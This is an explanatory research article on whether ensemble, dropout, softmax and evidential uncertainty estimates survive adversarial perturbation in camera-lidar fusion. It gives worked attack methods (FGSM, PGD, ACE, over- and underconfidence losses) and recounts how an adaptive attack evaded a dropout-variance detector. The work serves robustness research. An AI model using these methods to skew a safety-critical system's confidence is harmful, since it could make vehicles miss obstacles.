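# Whether ensemble, dropout and evidential uncertainty estimates survive adversarial perturbation

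## What are the four uncertainty estimates, and how does a fusion system use them?

In machine learning, an uncertainty estimate is a number attached to a prediction that indicates how much to trust it. Higher uncertainty means lower confidence. Sensor fusion combines several inputs into one decision, such as a camera image and a scan from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a self-driving car, the camera's network may detect an object on the road where the lidar's network detects nothing. One way to settle the disagreement is to give more influence to the network with the lower uncertainty. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker computes to alter a network's output, complicate this because the uncertainty is also an output.

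Disagreement between the two sensors is common. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, the camera alone 8.6%, the lidar alone 22.4%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. On those totals lidar looks like the better sensor, and a designer might simply give it a larger fixed weight. For some objects that would be a mistake. The camera alone found 16.8% of the traffic cones and the lidar alone 14.3%, whereas for trucks the figures were 2.9% and 24.2%. (The exact shares depend on the pair of detectors.)

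Weather and light also affect how well each sensor works. *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cameras cope badly with poor lighting and blocked views, while lidar and radar suffer from signal interference. Setting each network's weight from its uncertainty could in principle handle the cone, the truck and the fog without a separate rule for each. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) similarly argued that a car whose detection network is not confident about an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors for braking. But this only helps if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, and there are several different ways to compute them.

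### Softmax scores and calibration

A classifier ends in one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z_1, ..., z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax score is the largest of the class probabilities that softmax computes from the network's logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the score is 0.84. Computing the score requires only the forward pass (one run of the input through the network) that produces the prediction.

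The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A 110-layer image classifier tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. It was more accurate than an older five-layer network, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

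Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits above become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the score drops from 0.84 to 0.63. An engineer chooses T by minimising the usual training loss (cross-entropy) on labelled examples kept out of training. Choosing T takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut the CIFAR-100 classifier's calibration error to 1.3%.

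Temperature scaling is still the most popular method for curbing overconfidence, according to Mattei and Loureiro (2026) in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They prove that a higher temperature raises the model's uncertainty in a quite general sense, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every score to 1.

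The more serious limitation for attacked inputs is that the method assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker's inputs violate this assumption. T is a constant fitted on clean data, so it does not adjust to individual inputs. If a perturbation pushes the logits to 12, 0 and 0, the score at T = 2 is still 0.995.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

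Two of the other estimates run several versions of a network on the same input and read uncertainty from the spread of the outputs.

A deep ensemble is a handful of separately trained networks. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the M members start from different random weights and see the full training set in different random orders. For classification the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities, p = (1/M) Σ_m p_m. For a quantity such as distance, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the combined values are

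μ = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m and σ² = (1/M) Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ²

Suppose two ensemble members place an obstacle at 20 and 24 metres, each with variance 1. The combined mean is 22 metres and the combined variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the noise each member predicts and 4 from their disagreement. The recommended ensemble size, M, is 5, which means training and storing five networks and running five forward passes per input.

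Jain and Bates (2025) stress in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that the members of an ensemble share the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds. Their disagreement therefore reflects how much randomness in training affects a prediction, but not how much a different sample of training data would have changed it. In Jain and Bates's experiments, training randomness had the larger effect, which they take to explain why ensembles work so well in practice. Sharing training data is a security concern, however, because networks trained on the same images may well share a weakness, and where they do, they can all be wrong while disagreeing very little.

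Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step; Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at test time. The system passes the same input through the network N times, with different units off each time, and computes

mean = (1/N) Σ_n y_n and variance = (1/N) Σ_n y_n² − mean²

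where y_n is the output of pass n. (When the network predicts a quantity, the formula adds a constant for noise in the data.) Gal and Ghahramani got a reasonable estimate from 10 passes, showed 100 in their classification example and used 1,000 to draw smooth plots. That makes dropout cheaper than an ensemble to train and store and often dearer to run, although the passes can go in parallel.

Their classification example shows why repeated passes are useful. They gradually rotated an image of the digit 1 until the network began to classify it as a 5. At those angles, the outputs of the 100 passes varied widely. A single pass might have given the 5 a high softmax score, but the variation showed that the classification deserved little trust. The rotated digits were unusual inputs, however, and nobody had chosen them to make the passes agree.

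### Evidential networks

An evidential network aims to report its own ignorance in a single forward pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with one whose outputs cannot be negative. They call output e_k the evidence for class k, and define

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, vacuity u = K/S

The numbers α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The distribution is spread out when the α_k are small and concentrated when they are large. Its mean, α_k/S, gives the predicted probability of class k. Each class also gets a belief, e_k/S, and the beliefs and the vacuity together sum to 1.

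With ten classes and no evidence, every α_k is 1, S is 10 and the vacuity is 10/10 = 1, which means total ignorance. With 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others, S is 50, the vacuity falls to 10/50 = 0.2, the belief in the first class is 40/50 = 0.8 and its predicted probability is 41/50 = 0.82.

The evidence e_k is a learned function of the input, as a logit is, rather than a count of observations. The training loss rewards evidence for the correct class, and a penalty pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues phase in this penalty over the first ten epochs. This training does not guarantee low evidence for inputs unlike the training data, because that depends on how the learned function generalises.

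Vacuity also measures only the total amount of evidence, not how it is divided among the classes. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three classes and α = [6, 6, 6]. The vacuity is low, at 3/18 or about 0.17, even though the network assigns each class a probability of one third.

### Entropy, variance and mutual information

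Ensembles and dropout produce a set of probability vectors, and there is more than one way to boil the set down to a single number. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out the main candidates. Predictive entropy is the spread of the averaged probabilities p:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Expected entropy is the entropy of each member's (or dropout pass's) prediction, averaged over members. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the expected entropy, so it captures the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. The variance score is the variance of each class's probability across members, averaged over classes.

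Three members and two classes, A and B, are enough to show how these come apart.

| Members' probabilities for A | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is nearly the same in the first two rows. In the first, the members agree that two classes are about equally likely, as they might for a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and more training examples would not remove it. In the second row, the members are nearly certain of different answers. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge in the model, and mutual information detects it. Variance does much the same because, as Smith and Gal show, it is proportional to the leading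 term in a series expansion of mutual information.

The third row matters most for what an attacker can do. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. Anything that makes the averaged prediction nearly certain therefore also brings mutual information close to zero. Smith and Gal note that ordinary attacks on the predicted class tend to push the prediction this way, since raising the probability of one class lowers the entropy of the whole prediction.

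### How certainty becomes a weight

A fusion system gives each input, or stream, a fusion weight that sets its influence on the result. The simplest design averages the streams' class probabilities in proportion to their confidence. Other designs weight streams by the inverse of their uncertainty. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector of 3D objects, the camera and lidar branches each predict a variance for every cell of a bird's-eye map, and a stream with a quarter of the other's variance counts four times as much in that cell. Evidential systems can merge the streams' evidence. Han and colleagues combine the beliefs and vacuities of several streams with a reduced form of Dempster's rule, a classical formula for pooling evidence, so a stream with high vacuity contributes little. Wang and colleagues list ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout among the popular estimators in sensor fusion, but their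 own system, CRUISE, measures how far a scene's features lie from stored training examples and has a vision-language model refine the result. They tested it on sensor corruptions, which, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not designed to make a stream seem reliable.

### What an attacker may do

Measuring how easily a perturbation distorts an estimate requires a limit on the perturbation's size. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel's brightness by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. People generally do not notice changes of that size.

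Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that moves some function of the network's output as far as possible. For an attack on the predicted class that function is the loss L, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and shifts each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

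x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

(The same trick has a defensive use. The ensemble recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues includes an optional step that trains each member on FGSM-perturbed inputs as well as clean ones, with ε at 1% of the input range.)

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and usually does more damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It works like this:

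1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small amount, say 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, and if there is time, begin again from another random point.

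Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD does. However, the conjecture is about the loss, and an attacker can replace the loss with any differentiable quantity, including an uncertainty estimate.

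Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, can send queries and watch the outputs, or train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the perturbation transfers. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks. Attacking an ensemble also takes more computation than attacking a single network. Every PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through each network under attack, so 20 steps take 100 such pairs against a five-member ensemble, compared with 20 against a single softmax or evidential network.

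### Measuring the damage: risk-coverage curves and AURC

An attack on the predicted class lowers accuracy, but damage to the uncertainty estimates may not, so it needs a separate measure. The most widely used one comes from selective prediction, where a system accepts the predictions it is confident about and passes the rest to a human or a fallback. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage as the system accepts less confident predictions gives the risk-coverage curve, and AURC is the area under it.

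Here are five predictions in order of confidence, two of them wrong.

| Accepted so far | Confidence of the latest | Correct? | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | no | 2/5 |

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, give the standard formula for a finite sample, which here amounts to the average of the last column, 0.197. If both errors had ranked last, the AURC would be 0.13, the best possible with two errors in five predictions. If an attacker leaves all five predicted classes unchanged but alters the confidences so that the two errors rank first, the error rates become 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and AURC rises to 0.713 while accuracy stays at 60%. This is why *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty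 Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), which introduced this kind of attack, reports AURC alongside accuracy.

The measure penalizes confident errors heavily. Under the weights that Zhou and colleagues derive, an error in the most confident of five predictions adds more than eleven times as much to the score as an error in the least confident. Critics object that the measure uses only the accepted predictions at each level. A variant called AUGRC instead averages the risk of undetected failures over all predictions.

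Values from different papers may not be directly comparable because conventions differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. For the five predictions above, this gives 0.196, almost the same as before, but without the division the same curve gives 0.157.

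AURC falls further short of what a designer needs for sensor fusion, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If an attack halved every confidence from a camera's network, the camera's AURC would not change, but a system that weights camera against lidar by confidence would shift towards the lidar on every input.

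## How is an attack on uncertainty different from an attack on the label?

An attacker may be able to make a fused system go wrong by changing only how sure the camera's network is, and not what it predicts, because the fusion weight depends on that uncertainty. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) call a perturbation designed to change the predicted class a label attack, and one designed to change the uncertainty estimate an uncertainty attack. Both work within a perturbation budget and can use the same gradient methods, but the attacker optimises a different function in each and therefore needs a different amount of budget.

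### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Write U(x) for the uncertainty a model reports on input x, and δ for the perturbation. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, express both directions of attack in one line:

minimise γ · U(x + δ), with δ inside the budget ε

With γ = 1, this is an overconfidence attack, which minimizes the reported uncertainty. With γ = −1, it is an underconfidence attack, which maximizes it. Neither definition depends on whether the predicted class changes.

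An overconfidence attack harms integrity, because people or later modules accept unreliable outputs. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a crowd-counting tool that undercounts in bad light. If its uncertainty is also low, the police officers using it will believe the count. An underconfidence attack harms availability. Even if the outputs are correct, a doctor who sees high uncertainty on every tumour scan has to recheck them all.

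In sensor fusion, an attack on uncertainty can also make the final prediction wrong. Suppose the camera has detected a traffic cone that the lidar missed. An underconfidence attack on the camera makes the system rely on the lidar instead, so the car fails to detect the cone.

Success is also harder to define for an attack on uncertainty. A label attack succeeds when the predicted class differs from the true one, but an image has no "true uncertainty" to compare with. Ledda and colleagues instead ask whether higher uncertainty still goes with a higher chance of error, and an attack succeeds if it breaks that link. On this view, the damage comes from false certainty about wrong predictions and about inputs unlike the training data, while making a network more certain of a correct prediction does little damage by itself.

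### What the attacker optimises

For estimates that come from several dropout passes or ensemble members, the 2023 paper compares three ways to lower the uncertainty.

The minimum variance attack minimises the variance of the predicted probabilities across dropout passes or ensemble members. In practice, the attackers minimised the logarithm of the variance, which worked better. The attack reduces only disagreement, so it has no effect when the members already agree that two classes are equally likely.

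The auto-target attack comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). The attacker picks the most likely wrong class c and minimises −log p_c, where p_c is the average probability of c across members. This average can approach 1 only if every member's probability does, so a strong enough attack produces a wrong answer on which all members agree.

The stabilising attack uses the same formula but takes c to be the class the model already predicts. It makes the model more confident in that prediction rather than changing it, and so lowers both entropy and variance. In most of the 2023 comparisons, it lowered uncertainty more than the other two attacks.

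Ledda and colleagues defined the underconfidence attack in 2023 but did not run it. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, supplies a loss for it:

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

This is smallest when all K classes have equal probability, which is also when entropy is highest. The follow-up measures how far an attacker can raise or lower a prediction's entropy within a given budget, and calls the range between the two extremes the uncertainty span. The span is useful because a model that resists one attack goal may fail against another.

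These losses are for classifiers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows how to steer the whole predicted distribution of a quantity, which is closer to the case of a sensor estimating a distance. In one experiment, a winery misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency, whose model is a small Bayesian neural network. The attacker aimed for twice the predicted quality and four times the variance. The model's predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from nearly zero to over 0.9.

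### The price of certainty in a two-class example

A linear classifier with two classes is enough to compare how large a perturbation each attack needs. Let z be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class, so that the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because z is a weighted sum of the inputs, the best attack shifts every input by ε in whichever direction helps, and z moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that sum is 500. The figure is invented but plausible, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and weights with an average size of about 0.16 would add up to it.

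A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.41 and a confidence of 0.9 to z = 2.20. The perturbation size each attack needs is the difference between the starting and target values of z (or their sum, where the label flips), divided by 500.

| Attacker's goal | Shift in z | ε needed | In brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, same class | 1.79 | 0.0036 | 0.9 |
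| Lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, same class | 1.79 | 0.0036 | 0.9 |
| Flip a 0.9 prediction | 2.20 | 0.0044 | 1.1 |
| Flip a 0.6 prediction and reach 0.9 in the other class | 2.60 | 0.0052 | 1.3 |
| Flip a 0.9 prediction and reach 0.9 in the other class | 4.39 | 0.0088 | 2.2 |

If the camera's network is already wrong with confidence 0.6, the attacker can raise that confidence to 0.9 with a smaller perturbation than it takes to flip a confident prediction. If the network is right but unsure, a confident error takes a somewhat larger perturbation. If it is right and sure, a confident error takes twice the perturbation needed for the flip alone. Real networks are not linear, and the perturbation needed varies from image to image, so the example is only a guide to the order of these cases.

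When confidence is already high, raising it also takes a larger shift than lowering it. Going from 0.9 down to 0.8 takes a shift of 0.81, whereas going up to 0.99 takes 2.40. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) measured a similar asymmetry by counting the queries needed to move an image classifier's confidence about ten points from roughly 90% without changing the label. On CIFAR-100, lowering the confidence took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. From 80%, the gap was much smaller, at 6.5 against 9.8, as the linear example would predict. Arce and colleagues likewise found it easier to increase the entropy of handwritten digits than to reduce the entropy of letters, which were absent from their network's training data.

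### Why uncertainty rises and then falls

The last row of the table doesn't show that entropy rises before it falls. To go from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one, the prediction has to pass through z = 0, where both classes have probability 0.5 and entropy is at its peak. Entropy starts to fall only after the label flips, and it returns to its original value at ε = 0.0088, twice the budget needed for the flip.

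Disagreement between ensemble members changes in the same way. Suppose three members start with z at 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8, and the attack shifts all three z values by the same amount.

| ε | Members' probabilities for the original class | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0044 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.0065 |
| 0.0088 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.07 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0132 | 0.018, 0.012, 0.008 | 0.00002 |

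When the label flips, the variance is about seven times its starting value. By the last row it is about a fiftieth of its starting value, even though the members' logits are still exactly as far apart. Softmax is steep near 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so the same gap between logits produces a large gap in probability at the boundary and almost none far beyond it.

Ledda and colleagues describe the same two stages for the auto-target attack, and point out that the uncertainty depends heavily on which perturbed image the attacker keeps. The first image that fools the classifier is near the boundary and has high uncertainty. If the attacker instead keeps the image with the lowest uncertainty, the uncertainty falls steadily as the budget grows. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest. With κ = 0, the network only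 just misclassifies the image. In the two-class example, κ = 2.2 would require a confidence of 0.9.

### ACE: keeping every label

The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, called ACE for "attack on confidence estimation", avoids the detour by never crossing the boundary. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. For each image the attacker does the following:

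1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's softmax score with respect to the image, and keep only the sign for each pixel.
2. If the prediction is correct, shift every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score. If it is wrong, shift every pixel in the direction that raises the score.
3. Check the predicted class. If it is the same as before, keep the perturbed image.
4. If it has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt keeps the class, leave the image alone.

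An attack on uncertainty leaves the labels unchanged, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice it. Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv, who invented ACE, argue that such an attack also needs inherently smaller perturbations than a label attack. This is clearly true for correct predictions, which must stop short of the decision boundary. It is less clear for wrong predictions, which the attack pushes away from the boundary with no natural stopping point. In the linear example, raising a wrong prediction's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a larger ε than flipping its label would.

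Their other argument, that ACE can succeed partially, is stronger. The ranking gets worse as soon as one wrong prediction overtakes one correct prediction in confidence. In the five-prediction example used earlier to explain AURC, a correct prediction had confidence 0.70 and a wrong one 0.60. If all five came from the linear classifier, moving just those two towards each other would swap them at an ε of just over 0.00044, about a tenth of the ε needed to flip a 0.9 prediction. The swap would raise AURC from 0.197 to 0.247.

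ACE is limited because the attacker has to know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a second, accurate model as a proxy for the true labels. They also mention attackers who don't care whether the predictions are correct, such as someone who wants a lender's model to assign high confidence to every loan approval. An attacker altering the image of a particular object presumably knows what the object is.

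How much the true labels help an attacker depends on which metric the attacker wants to damage. Obadinma and colleagues ran a similar attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier with 88% accuracy, lowering its confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones. This increased the expected calibration error from 0.05 to 0.61. Lowering confidence in every prediction, which requires no true labels, increased the error to 0.54, because most predictions were correct. But AURC depends only on the order of the confidences, and an attacker needs the labels or a good proxy to reverse that order.

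### Four measures of cost

Comparing how easily an attacker can fool different estimators requires counting the same things each time. Four matter here.

The first is the budget, ε. Because of the halving, ACE often uses a smaller change than the limit allows, so its results also give an "effective ε", the average size used. Galil and El-Yaniv tested budgets as small as 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a hundredth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the image would erase a change that small. The attack could work only if the attacker fed numbers straight into the network.

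Access means what the attacker can see, and it varies even among black-box attackers. Obadinma and colleagues' black-box attacker reads the confidence after each query, while ACE's sees only the predicted class and takes gradients from substitute networks. In Arce and colleagues' wine experiment, attackers with intermediate access, who had the training data but not the architecture, did almost as well as white-box attackers. The network had a single hidden layer of three units, though, so the result is weak evidence about large image models.

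An attack's computation is the number of gradients it computes, or the number of queries it makes if the attacker has no access to gradients. Ledda and colleagues' attack on dropout took 150 steps and averaged 30 passes at each, so it needed 4,500 gradient computations per image. ACE computes one gradient per network and checks the label a few times. On German traffic signs, Obadinma and colleagues' black-box underconfidence attack lowered a classifier's average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59 with a median of 103 queries per image.

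Knowledge of the true label is the last cost. It varies between attacks that otherwise look alike.

| Attack | What the attacker pushes for | True label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | Agreement between passes or members | No |
| Auto-target | High probability for the likeliest wrong class | Yes, or the current prediction as a stand-in |
| Stabilising | High probability for the current class | No |
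| Underconfidence (2024 loss) | Equal probability for all classes | No |
| ACE | Low confidence if right, high if wrong | Yes, or a proxy |

All of these experiments altered the network's input directly instead of putting a physical object in front of a sensor. A physical attack would add difficulties that these measures leave out.

### Why label attacks do not test an uncertainty estimate

Researchers still often judge an uncertainty estimate by running a label attack and checking whether the uncertainty goes up. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) did this with FGSM and PGD, saw the dropout variance rise, and concluded that it can flag unreliable predictions. They concede that other attacks might not have the same effect. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and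 Bias Repair* (2025) calls dropout uncertainty a reliable signal after similar tests on photographs of faces.

In such a test, the attacker isn't trying to keep the uncertainty low, so it can rise or fall depending on where the attack stops. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three strong label attacks, with an ε of only 1/255, on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On most of the 16 datasets, all three attacks lowered the entropy, so CLIP was wrong and more confident than before. Kopetzki and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2020, when some of their models detected one-step FGSM attacks better than the stronger PGD attacks.

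Carlini and Wagner (2017) grade such tests by how much the attacker knows. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector was trained but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows both and designs an adaptive attack, one built to beat that particular defence. They argue that any defence should easily pass the zero-knowledge test, and that passing it proves little. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks but failed every time against an adaptive attack that needed only about 10% more distortion. They also warn that attacking with the most obvious loss function can make a defence look much stronger than it is, so one failed adaptive attack doesn't show that the defence is robust.

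Detectors tuned to label attacks can miss uncertainty attacks as well. Obadinma and colleagues tested SpectralDefense, which had separated clean CIFAR-100 images from black-box label attacks perfectly, with a score of 100 where 50 is chance. Against the overconfidence version of the same attack its score was 52. (It still managed 94 against a white-box overconfidence attack, so the failure was not general.)

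A better metric doesn't fix the problem if the attack still targets the label. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports AURC under a PGD attack for networks trained to resist it. With a standard version of that training on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy from 85% to 54% and raised AURC, in percent, from 3.4 to 23.6. Much of that rise comes from the extra errors, since at 54% accuracy even a perfect ranking of the predictions would give an AURC of about 12.5. If an attack leaves the predicted labels unchanged, any rise in AURC must come from a worse ranking.

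## Does Monte Carlo dropout reveal attacked inputs?

Monte Carlo dropout reveals some attacked inputs, mainly those from weak attacks and from attacks that stop as soon as the label flips. An attacker who continues after the label flips, or who targets the dropout passes directly, can produce wrong predictions on which nearly all the passes agree.

### The 2017 detector

Natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a perturbation that changes the network's label without changing what a person sees should push the image off this manifold, to where the network had no training data. To detect this, they used a density estimate, which compares the image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted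 class. This estimate can miss an image that lands close to the wrong class without belonging to it, so they also measured the variance of the network's outputs over 50 dropout passes.

They then ran several label attacks and counted how often the attacked image had a higher variance than the original.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Repeated FGSM steps, stopping at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
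| Repeated FGSM steps, continuing well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA (alters a few pixels strongly) | 98.7% | 93.5% |

Variance seems to be a good indicator of an attack in every row but the third. When the attack continued past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, 96% of the attacked images had a variance no higher than before the attack. Variance rose and then fell in this real network, as it did in the two-class example, although the attack wasn't designed to lower it.

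The full detector still worked on those images, because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of them. A logistic regression on both measures scored 95.4% for that attack and 85.5% for all the attacks on CIFAR-10. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, so 50% is guessing. But Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on examples of the same attacks, so it could learn to treat unusually low variance as suspicious too. A fusion system that trusts the stream with the lower variance would instead give such images more weight.

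### How an adaptive attack got past it

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the variance test on its own, with 30 passes and a fixed threshold. On MNIST it caught 96% of the images from two weak attacks, FGSM and JSMA, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. It also caught 75% of the images from their own stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when they ran that attack without trying to evade the test. Several of the other detectors they tried were close to useless on CIFAR-10.

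Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class, whose logit is the largest whenever the variance exceeds the threshold, and tried to avoid that class. The attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, because the gradient of the variance changes by orders of magnitude and no single setting balances it against the size of the perturbation. The gradient changes this much because the variance is computed from probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

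Instead they removed the variance from the objective altogether. They drew K dropout masks (a mask is one random choice of which units to switch off) and froze each of them, which gave K ordinary networks. Then they minimised

Σ_k max( max_{i≠t} Z_{k,i} − Z_{k,t}, −κ )

where Z_{k,i} is the logit of class i in network k and t is the class the attacker wants. If K is large and all K networks predict t by a good margin, almost any fresh mask will too, and the variance will be low even though the attacker never computed it. This attack beat the detector 98% of the time.

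Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that an attack should count as successful only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. They call the share of attacks that do both the joint success rate. The attack that ignored the detector had a joint success rate of at most 25% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

Evading detection required larger changes to the images. The average distortion (the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels) rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, the MNIST distortion is about 33 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which people may begin to notice. The CIFAR-10 distortion is about 5 levels, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

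Carlini and Wagner explain the increase by comparing it with a transfer attack. A perturbation that works whatever the dropout mask must work on networks the attacker has never seen, so it has to be larger. Dropout thus made the white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one. On MNIST, 90% of the perturbations also worked on a dropout network trained on different data, and 98% did with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in their survey that was "not completely broken".

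### Why randomness does not hide the gradient

Monte Carlo dropout changes the network at random on every pass, but the defender's prediction is an average over masks, and the variance is computed from such averages. An attacker with white-box access can therefore draw masks from the same distribution and average the resulting gradients to estimate how the defender's averages will respond to a change in the image. The estimate is noisy, with an error proportional to 1/√K for K masks, but it is unbiased.

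Suppose that for one pixel the gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across masks, and that the noise is roughly normal. With one mask, the attacker gets the sign wrong 37% of the time. Averaging over 10 masks reduces this to 15%, over 30 to 3%, and over 100 to below 0.1%. Even one fresh mask per step would be enough, because over 40 steps the pixel would move the right way about 25 times and the wrong way about 15.

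Halving the noise takes an attacker four times as many passes, so randomness does increase the computation an attack requires. A defender could increase it further by switching off more units, but that also makes the defender's estimate noisier, and the defender has to run extra passes on every input, not just the attacked ones.

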